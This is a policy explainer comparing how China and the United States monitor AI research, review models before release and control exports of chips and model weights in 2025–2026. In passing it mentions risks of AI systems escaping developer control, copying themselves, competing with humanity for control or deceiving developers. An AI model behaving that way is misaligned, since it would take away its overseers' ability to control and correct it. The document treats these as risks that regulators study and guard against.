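# Research monitoring and export controls for advanced AI in China and the United States

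## What is being compared, and who makes the rules

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in China and the United States. Both governments monitor parts of that work, restrict what may leave the country and worry about misuse, such as someone using an AI model to break into a power grid's computers. They act through different offices and laws, and they do not always monitor the same things. Many of the rules are very new. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped foreign nationals from using two models made by the American company Anthropic, then lifted the order 18 days later. In October China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed export controls on the country's largest AI models, and the proposal was still a draft in the second half of November.

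### Laws, practices and norms

Arguments about Chinese and American AI policy often mix up what the law requires, what companies and officials do, and what other countries are entitled to expect. Legal requirements are the easiest of these to identify. Since 19 November 2026, for example, sellers have needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre that does "significant" computing for companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

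A practice is something people do regularly, whether or not they are required to. For example, Chinese AI companies tend to publish their models for others to download, though no law or other rule requires it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) attributes this practice to the companies' wish to have developers build on their models.

A norm is an expectation about conduct that states or researchers treat as binding or proper, whether or not it is written into law. China and the United States have both committed to keep humans in command of their nuclear arsenals, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. No court is likely to enforce that commitment, but either government could fairly accuse the other of breaking it. It is a weak international norm because only two states have made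 it, but it is more than a difference between two countries' laws, which does not by itself break any norm.

### What a government can watch

Research monitoring is any arrangement that lets someone outside a project learn what AI research a team is doing and question, delay or stop it. China's trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 ethics measures), which ten government bodies issued in spring 2026, apply at the research stage. A government can also examine a model when it reaches the public, or track the chips and computing power needed for training.

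China's algorithm registry covers models and algorithms in public use. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes it as an online government database for algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Developers must report how they train and deploy the algorithm and which datasets they use, and complete a security self-assessment. The public sees a shorter version of the filing. The nearest federal equivalent in the United States is voluntary. Under a presidential order of June 2026, companies may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration settled the details in August but had not published them by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

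Which of these a state watches depends largely on what it fears. Sheehan traces the registry to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms decided what people read. An algorithm with no audience hardly matters to that concern, however risky it might be as research. American chip controls began with a different fear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, says its 2022 and 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

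Export controls can also affect research outside a government's jurisdiction. American officials cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing, but they can refuse a licence for chips it is trying to buy. Chips are also easier to track than research ideas because they are physical goods with a maker, a buyer and a shipment, while an idea may leave no trace until someone publishes it.

Sometimes the gap is legal. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the November 2026 rule as a major departure from that advice. Until then, the US government controlled where a chip went but did much less to regulate who used it over the internet.

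### Weights, access and computing power

An advanced AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights (or parameters, which means the same thing here), that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its training data and code stay private. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, and customers typically use the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request over the internet to the company's computers and gets back an answer.

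In a podcast from the think tank Brookings, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), former White House technology official R. David Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how much open-weight models disclose. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that Chinese companies that publish weights still withhold the training data and the code used to prepare it and train the model. Outsiders can therefore run and adapt the model but cannot repeat its training.

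For export policy, who keeps control after release matters more. A company can switch off API access, as Anthropic did for every customer of its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models on the day the Commerce Department's order arrived, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even API access gives a company incomplete control, because a rival can train its own model on the answers it gets, a technique known as distillation.

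The usual measure of the computing that goes into training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. It is a total, like the distance a car has covered. (Chip makers also quote operations per second, which is a speed.) A common rule of thumb puts the total at

training compute ≈ 6 × weights in use × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or piece of a word. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to the largest Chinese models as of October 2026, which ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts at roughly 2 × 10^25.

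Regulators like the FLOP count because a developer can work it out without testing what the model can do, but it is only a proxy for capability. It makes many Chinese models look weaker than they are because they use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only a small part of the model for each token. ChinaTalk considers the total number of weights a much better guide to the leading Chinese models, although a developer can choose a size just under a legal limit.

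The same threshold, 10^26 FLOP, appears in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, a BIS rule of January 2025, California's SB 53 and MOFCOM's October 2026 draft, according to ChinaTalk. MOFCOM's published answers to questions, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), describe the new controls in general as following common international practice. That may be a fair description of practice, but it is weak evidence of a norm. A month after the Chinese draft appeared, BIS deleted its own control on model weights, including the 10^26 threshold, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

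### How an export licence works

An export control requires government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign places, persons or uses. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an exporter first checks whether the item matches an entry on a control list. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If it does and no exception applies, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for one.

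BIS often announces in advance whether it will lean towards approving or denying licence applications. The January 2025 rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was meant to work this way. It required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to any country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that applications for Japan, Germany and a short list of other partners would start from a presumption of approval, and all others from a presumption of denial. BIS can depart from either presumption in a particular case, but a company facing a presumption of denial may decide not to apply.

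China sorts technology into three classes for export, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Companies may export most technology freely once they register the contract, but they need a licence for restricted technology and may not export prohibited technology. MOFCOM lists the restricted and prohibited technologies in a catalogue. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue is based on China's Foreign Trade Law and its technology trade regulations, and is separate from China's controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

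The two countries' labels for unfinished rules can be misleading. An American "interim final rule" is binding once it takes effect, even while the agency is still collecting comments. MOFCOM's Announcement 48 of 2026 (the October 2026 draft catalogue) is a proposal, so its bans and licence requirements do not yet apply. However, one requirement took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the proposed list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to mistake this registration for a licence or ignore it.

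### Who makes the rules in the United States

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR. Its authority comes from Congress, chiefly through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The limits of that authority are unsettled. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to control rented computing. BIS then issued its November 2026 remote-access rule under the existing statute.

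The White House can drive the process directly. In a press release, BIS (2026) describes the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government about whether to issue the rule. On safety, the White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord of 29 September in which six technology companies promised audits and outside evaluations. It also describes a Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, that will coordinate federal policy. President Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so BIS now refers to AI chips as super intelligence chips.

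The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models but issues no export licences. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press (AP) story published by América TeVé, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre has no permanent head, and two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story fear political pressure on the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it money and attention.

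U.S. states do not license exports, but they can regulate AI developers. The most relevant example is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

### Who makes the rules in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers algorithms and public-facing AI services. Sheehan called it the clear leader in Chinese AI regulation in 2023, but thought its position might weaken once rules moved beyond its speciality, the control of online content. Sheehan expected the Ministry of Science and Technology to gain influence, because officials were increasingly interested in regulating the research underlying AI products. An expert committee with ties to that ministry wrote China's early AI ethics principles, and the ministry drafted the text behind a 2022 party and government document on ethics in science, which named AI as an area of particular concern.

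The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industrial and telecommunications side. It usually issues rules jointly with other bodies, as it did with CAC and the police ministry for the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on synthetic media. Joint authorship is common in China and can make it hard to tell from a title page which body will enforce the rules.

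MOFCOM runs export controls and issued the October 2026 draft catalogue with the science ministry. CAC did not co-issue it, but this fits Sheehan's forecast only loosely, because MOFCOM has been revising the catalogue since 2001. Beijing also has other ways to keep technology at home. According to ChinaTalk, a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore.

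### Starting positions and main events

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, which are short of it partly because of US chip controls and partly because they have less money to spend. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone. American companies mostly sell closed models through subscriptions and API access, though Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all publish some open-weight models. Most leading Chinese developers release their weights, which costs them revenue but wins them users and trust abroad. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about building a machine that can match humans at every mental task than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and schools.

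- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them.
- 17 October 2023: BIS reinforces the 2022 chip controls.
- 13 January 2025: BIS announces the AI Diffusion Rule, with the first US control on closed model weights.
- May 2025: BIS decides not to enforce that rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.
- 9 October 2025: MOFCOM announces wide controls on rare earths, which Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) describes.
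- Spring 2026: Ten Chinese government bodies issue the 2026 ethics measures.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the June 2026 directive).
- 30 June 2026: The department lifts the directive, according to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.
- 16 October 2026: MOFCOM and the science ministry publish the October 2026 draft catalogue, and interim registration begins.
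- 19 November 2026: The November 2026 remote-access rule takes effect and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

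## Monitoring research while it is under way

Under the 2026 ethics measures, China requires approval for a wide range of AI research before the work begins, whether or not the researchers release a model. The United States has no general rule of this kind. From October 2023 to January 2025, the federal government required companies to report their largest training runs. California now requires the biggest developers to report on the risks of models they use only internally.

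### From medical ethics to AI

Ethics review in China began in medicine and the life sciences. According to the law firm Han Kun's *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023), the government began extending it to other fields in 2019, at first through broad policy documents with little practical detail.

The detail came in MOST's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued with nine other bodies and which took effect on 1 December 2023. Organisations doing ethically sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI had to set up an ethics committee. For seven kinds of research, outside experts also had to check the committee's decision. Four of the seven are biological or medical, such as altering the genes of human embryos. The other three concern AI, and the 2026 ethics measures list the same three:

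- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

Outside review of these projects has therefore been compulsory, at least on paper, since 2023. The 2026 ethics measures mainly add a procedure designed for AI and a network of review centres for organisations that cannot conduct their own reviews.

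Published accounts give at least three dates for the new measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) gives 20 March, *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from the European standards project SESEC, gives 2 April, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives 3 April. The dates differ because ten bodies signed the notice on 20 March, but the lead ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), released it on 2 April, according to the text reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026). Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported it on 3 April.

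The measures take effect on the day of issue. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics (2026), which reprinted the Chinese text, gives that day as 20 March. The rules were therefore apparently in force for almost two weeks before the public could read them.

The science and technology committee of China's Central Military Commission co-issued the 2023 rules but did not sign the 2026 ones. The new measures may therefore have little effect on military AI research.

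### How a Chinese project gets approval

The 2026 ethics measures have no threshold for computing power or company size. They cover AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. These categories are very broad, but researchers make the first judgement themselves. Under the 2023 rules, which fill any gaps in the 2026 measures, a project leader applies for review if the organisation's own risk assessment finds that the project falls within the rules. A team that concludes, honestly or not, that its project poses no such risk does not apply for review.

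The measures refer back to the 2023 rules, which require an ethics committee only where research touches on ethically sensitive areas. This is a little narrower than Geopolitechs' interpretation, that every university, research institute and company developing AI must have one. Organisations that have no committee, or whose committee lacks the necessary expertise, must send their projects to an outside review centre. Researchers with no employer also use these centres, which ministries and provincial governments can set up.

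A committee needs at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation and specialists in AI, ethics and law. The organisation pays for the committee but must let it work independently.

In the application to the committee, the project leader must describe the algorithms, data sources, funding, staff, testing methods, and the expected product and its users. The leader also submits a risk assessment, a plan for preventing harm and handling emergencies, and a signed promise to follow ethical rules.

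An earlier draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), would have required applicants to assess the risks of "misuse, and abuse" as well as those of intended use. The final version requires them to assess only the risks of the expected application. The omission is significant because a model can work as its makers intended and still help a criminal. A committee may still ask about misuse, but an applicant can now complete the paperwork without considering it.

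At least five members must attend the review meeting. The 2023 rules require two thirds of those present to agree, so a meeting of five needs four votes. Members consider whether the project is useful, whether it is fair and protects privacy, and whether its workings can be explained and traced. They also check that users will be able to control the system and intervene when it goes wrong. The committee can approve the project, reject it, or send it back for changes and a second review. (Geopolitechs' unofficial translation has "approval after modification" for the last of these, but the Chinese text requires the committee to look again.)

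Two members can deal with low-risk projects and small changes to approved ones. If either objects or they disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. The main time limits are as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | Committee or review centre | 30 days after accepting the application |
| Appeal | Applicant, then the same committee or centre | 3 working days to appeal; 7 working days for a new decision if the appeal has merit |
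| Expert re-examination of listed work | Panel organised by a ministry or province | 30 days after receiving the application |
| Emergency review | Committee or review centre | 72 hours; for listed work, 36 hours for the stage before the expert panel |
| Follow-up | Committee or review centre | At least every 12 months; every 6 months for listed work |

The emergency route is for events such as a public health crisis, when a team may need to start work quickly. Follow-up allows the committee to suspend or end research it has already approved if the risks have changed.

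Listed projects go to an expert panel after the committee gives preliminary approval. State-owned companies and universities that answer directly to the central government apply to their ministry, and everyone else applies to the province. The panel has at least five specialists in the field, along with experts in ethics and law, and nobody from the committee may take part. Two thirds of the whole panel must agree on an opinion, and the committee bases its final decision on that opinion.

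A project may skip the expert panel if the government already checks its AI under the filing and licensing rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and if those rules make ethical compliance a condition. The committee still reviews the project. MIIT's explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption probably matters most for systems that can influence public opinion, since many of these must already go through filing before release. For them, the government's main check may still come when the product is nearly finished.

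The government learns little about individual projects outside the listed categories. Organisations must register each new committee on a national online platform within 30 days, and each project in a listed category within 30 days of its approval. They also report on the committee's work once a year. Ordinary AI projects do not need their own entries, so the people monitoring them are mostly the researchers' colleagues.

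The measures contain no penalties of their own, so investigators have to use other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules do specify violations, such as forging documents, starting without approval and going beyond the approved plan. But the punishment depends on which other law applies, which makes it hard for a company to know what penalty it would face for skipping a review.

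### The 2026 pilot

The Chinese government has been testing the system in selected cities. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) gives the pilot's dates as 1 June to 30 November. The pilot covers provinces that host national zones for AI innovation, each of which nominated one or two cities. According to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), companies and research institutions in the pilot must carry out ethics reviews.

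Each province was to hold at least three expert reviews during the six months. The pilot was also meant to produce more than five technical standards and a database of ethics cases. MIIT checks progress every month, and cities submit a summary when they finish. Successful areas can expect publicity, favourable policies and funding.

The target of three expert reviews is low. The list of projects that need them has been in force since December 2023, and the pilot deliberately covers provinces with a lot of AI development. If such reviews were already routine, a ministry would have little reason to set a minimum of one every two months. According to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin told reporters in late August that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews. The report gave no figure for how many reviews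 had taken place or how many projects had failed one.

### American reporting duties

The American duty to report came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about the work, how it protected the model from theft, who held the weights and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies also had to disclose very large computing clusters.

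This duty covered planned training, so it could apply to a project before a model existed. It did not require approval, so a company that had sent in its report could carry on, and the order gave officials no specific power to stop a training run.

The reporting system was also unfinished when it ended. BIS ran a trial survey of developers in 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reporting. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never completed the rule. The voluntary federal testing arrangement of June 2026 covers models in the last weeks before release, so it reaches little of the research stage.

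The clearest duty now covering unreleased models comes from a state law, California's SB 53. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must assess the catastrophic risks of using the model internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

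California's emergency office receives these summaries but does not license the research. If a developer breaks the law, the state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

The United States has research ethics committees that resemble the Chinese ones. These institutional review boards approve studies involving people under a federal regulation known as the Common Rule, and they can reject a study or stop it after it has begun. But the regulation covers research that involves people or their identifiable private information, and training a model does not by itself count. Boards must also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A Chinese AI ethics committee, by contrast, must consider what the finished technology could do to society.

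### A hospital agent under both systems

Suppose that a university group and a private company each start training an AI agent to adjust insulin doses for hospital patients without waiting for a doctor. Each plans a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of text and medical records. By the rule of thumb for training compute, each project needs about

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^11) = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

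In China, both teams need approval before they begin, because the agent poses an obvious risk to health and fits the listed category of highly autonomous systems almost perfectly. A university doing this kind of work should have its own committee. A small company may have to pay a review centre instead.

After the first review, the company applies to its province for the expert panel. The university does the same, unless it answers directly to a central ministry and applies to that ministry instead. The two stages can take 60 days, or longer if the case is complicated. Both teams then register the project and face a follow-up review at least every six months. Using patients' data may also make the project subject to separate ethics rules for medical research, which China's health authorities issued in February 2023.

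The filing exemption probably does not help either team, because the agent is a specialised tool for hospitals and not a public chatbot. But the wording leaves some room for other kinds of government approval, so a company might argue that medical device licensing should count.

In the United States, both projects would have fallen far below the 2023 reporting threshold, which was about 24,000 times the computing they need. SB 53 does not cover them either, because they need too little computing.

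The American university group would probably need approval from its review board if it used records that identify patients. If the hospital removed the identifying details first, the group could usually train the model without a full review. The company would often face even less oversight at this stage, because the Common Rule mainly applies to federally funded research. A privately funded company might deal only with the privacy rules that govern how the hospital shares its records.

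This changes when either team wants to try the agent on patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would almost certainly treat the agent as a medical device. A review board would have to approve the trial, and because a wrong insulin dose can kill, the FDA would normally have to give permission too. American patients would have considerable protection, but regulators might first hear about the project when the model was already trained. In China, a committee and a government-appointed panel should have examined it at the planning stage.

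### Does China monitor research more?

On paper, China's measures cover more research. They apply to both universities and companies, set no minimum for computing power, and allow a committee to refuse permission. The 2023 federal order covered a handful of companies at most and only required them to report. SB 53 is similarly narrow. An American university could train thousands of small but risky models without meeting the threshold in either.

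There is much less evidence that China enforces its rules. Local governments have adopted them, but this doesn't show that they are enforced. In December 2024, for example, Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a guideline that includes AI development among the activities needing review. The state-run Global Times' *China’s trial guideline on AI ethics contribution to world* praises the 2026 pilot as a move "from words to deeds", which suggests that implementation was just beginning. Stronger evidence would be a list of projects that committees had rejected or stopped, or of organisations that the government had punished for avoiding review.

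The United States also has an unimpressive record on enforcement. The federal government ran a trial survey and proposed a rule, but went no further. American review boards for human-subjects research are much better established, but they were not designed to oversee AI.

Chinese officials have mostly justified the measures by pointing to familiar harms. MIIT's explanation mentions algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for the pilot. The measures could cover catastrophic risks, since "public order" and "life and health" are broad terms and committees must check that people can control a system. But the measures do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their developers, and the three categories on the expert list do not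 clearly include a model with those abilities.

Suppose a company trains a very large general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only to write the company's own software. The model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks.

In California, a company with enough revenue would have to assess the catastrophic risks of using the model internally and send the state a summary. In China, the company would have to apply for ethics review if it judged that the research posed a risk to public order or one of the other listed interests. The application would not have to assess misuse, and the company could reasonably argue that a coding model did not belong on the expert list. If the committee agreed, the project would not need its own entry in the national platform. The hospital agent would be inspected more closely than the coding model, although it was developed with about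 70,000 times less computing.

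## Checks before release, and what each country counts as misuse

Before a company releases a model, Chinese regulators mainly check the content of its answers, while American officials care more about whether it could help someone break into computers or build a weapon. The US federal review is voluntary, and the state laws that bind developers do not require them to ask permission to release a model.

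### Whom each government fears, and why

Misuse means using a model to cause harm, but comparing two countries also requires knowing which harms each government has in mind and whom it expects to cause them.

China's binding rules are mostly about public opinion and social order. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or fake. The violator could be a user, such as a dissident or a fraudster, or the company itself, since a chatbot can give a banned answer to an innocent question. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must respond, for example by suspending the account,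 and report it to the authorities. This duty covers hacking as well as political offenses, but it applies only once the service is running.

China's Cybersecurity Law, which has banned breaking into networks since 2017, covers attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and payment systems. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators whose security failures disable critical infrastructure. They also added a clause that commits the state to support AI research, improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring, but does not set a test that developers must pass. In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears (2026) contrasts this clause with the separate AI law that China chose not to pass in 2025.

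Terrorists and criminals feature more in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC published in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports its warning that extremists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Science and Technology Daily, 2025) also lists misuse of critical infrastructure among the risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which could help criminals train malicious ones. The framework proposes keeping weapons data out of training, among other remedies, but for open-weight models it suggests little more than better assessment of security flaws.

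The framework also covers loss of human control. In Jiang's quotations, it describes a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. Strictly speaking, this is not misuse because it does not require a malicious user, so a tester would have to study what a model does when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful.

The framework is non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in it and expect political content to remain the main concern of China's binding rules. But guidance can quickly become standards in China. Ten days after the framework came out, the standards committee behind it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

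In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 is mainly about cyberattacks. A model qualifies for federal review because of its "advanced cyber capabilities", according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order does not mention biological weapons. SB 53 does, and so does the accord that six AI companies signed in September, under which companies are to watch for cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News.

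American officials also fear foreign military use, especially by China. Testing a model before release can do little to prevent this, because the abilities that help an army plan its supplies also help a shipping company. The government mostly relies on export controls instead.

Both governments worry about people outside any state's control. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the two countries would work out practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models" (quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, 2026). They also worry about each other. One contributor to the ChinaFile discussion writes that Chinese officials tried and failed to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and probably fear that someone will use a model like it against China. The two governments differ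 most on speech, which China treats as a possible harm in itself.

### Filing with the CAC

Article 17 of the 2023 measures applies to generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Their providers must complete a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative AI service with its provincial office. An app that uses an already filed model through an API needs only a local registration, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Each product must display its filing or registration number.

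MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026. Some of these services probably share an underlying model, so China does not necessarily have hundreds of independently trained large models. In Beijing, which had 216 of the filings, the average time to complete one had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

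The assessment follows a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It lists 31 types of risk. Of these, 29 concern illegal or "unhealthy" content, including political offences, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. The other two concern inaccurate and unreliable answers. The main checks are:

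- **Training data:** the provider samples each source and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy.
- **Answers:** at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- **Refusals:** the model must refuse extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and must answer everything else.

The rule on refusals prevents a chatbot from passing simply by refusing every question about China. The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, which required a model to refuse at least 95% of one set of test questions and no more than 5% of another. The second set included questions about China's political system and history.

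A 90% pass rate is fairly lenient, because a model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain banned content. Passing does not make those answers legal, and a provider that finds illegal content after launch must remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and tell the authorities.

The standard also requires providers to look for security flaws in their code and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. These checks protect the model from attackers but do not measure how useful it would be to them.

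The 2023 measures set no fines. Regulators apply the penalties in other laws, and where those laws have none, they can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Enforcement is better documented here than for China's ethics reviews. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to a monthly bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree. That total does not show how many of the products were dangerous and how many only lacked the required paperwork.

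The 2023 measures do not cover research or internal use, provided the developer does not offer the service to the public. A company waiting for its filing can therefore keep training its model and using it internally.

### The voluntary federal review

Under the June 2026 order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose trusted partners to get early access too, so that the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids, for example, have time to fix weaknesses.

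The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", so the government may see the model well over a month before the public does. News reports often wrongly describe the 30 days as ending with the public release. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The period requested in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

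The US administration has kept its review framework confidential, whereas anyone can download the Chinese standard. There is a decent case for keeping one part of it, the hacking test, secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to get a particular score. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has confirmed that the company submitted its Astra model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, because the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Small companies that haven't seen the rules cannot easily prepare for the review.

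It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the government's request, and did not release it broadly until 9 July. Hogue-Spears quotes a White House official saying that "no such permission is required or granted." But the Commerce Department had used its export powers against two Anthropic models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to cooperate.

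In the September accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the safeguards, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, which is a serious gap because testing is still unreliable. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings.

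### California, New York and Illinois

State laws put firmer duties on the largest developers.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, and a risk report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
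| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

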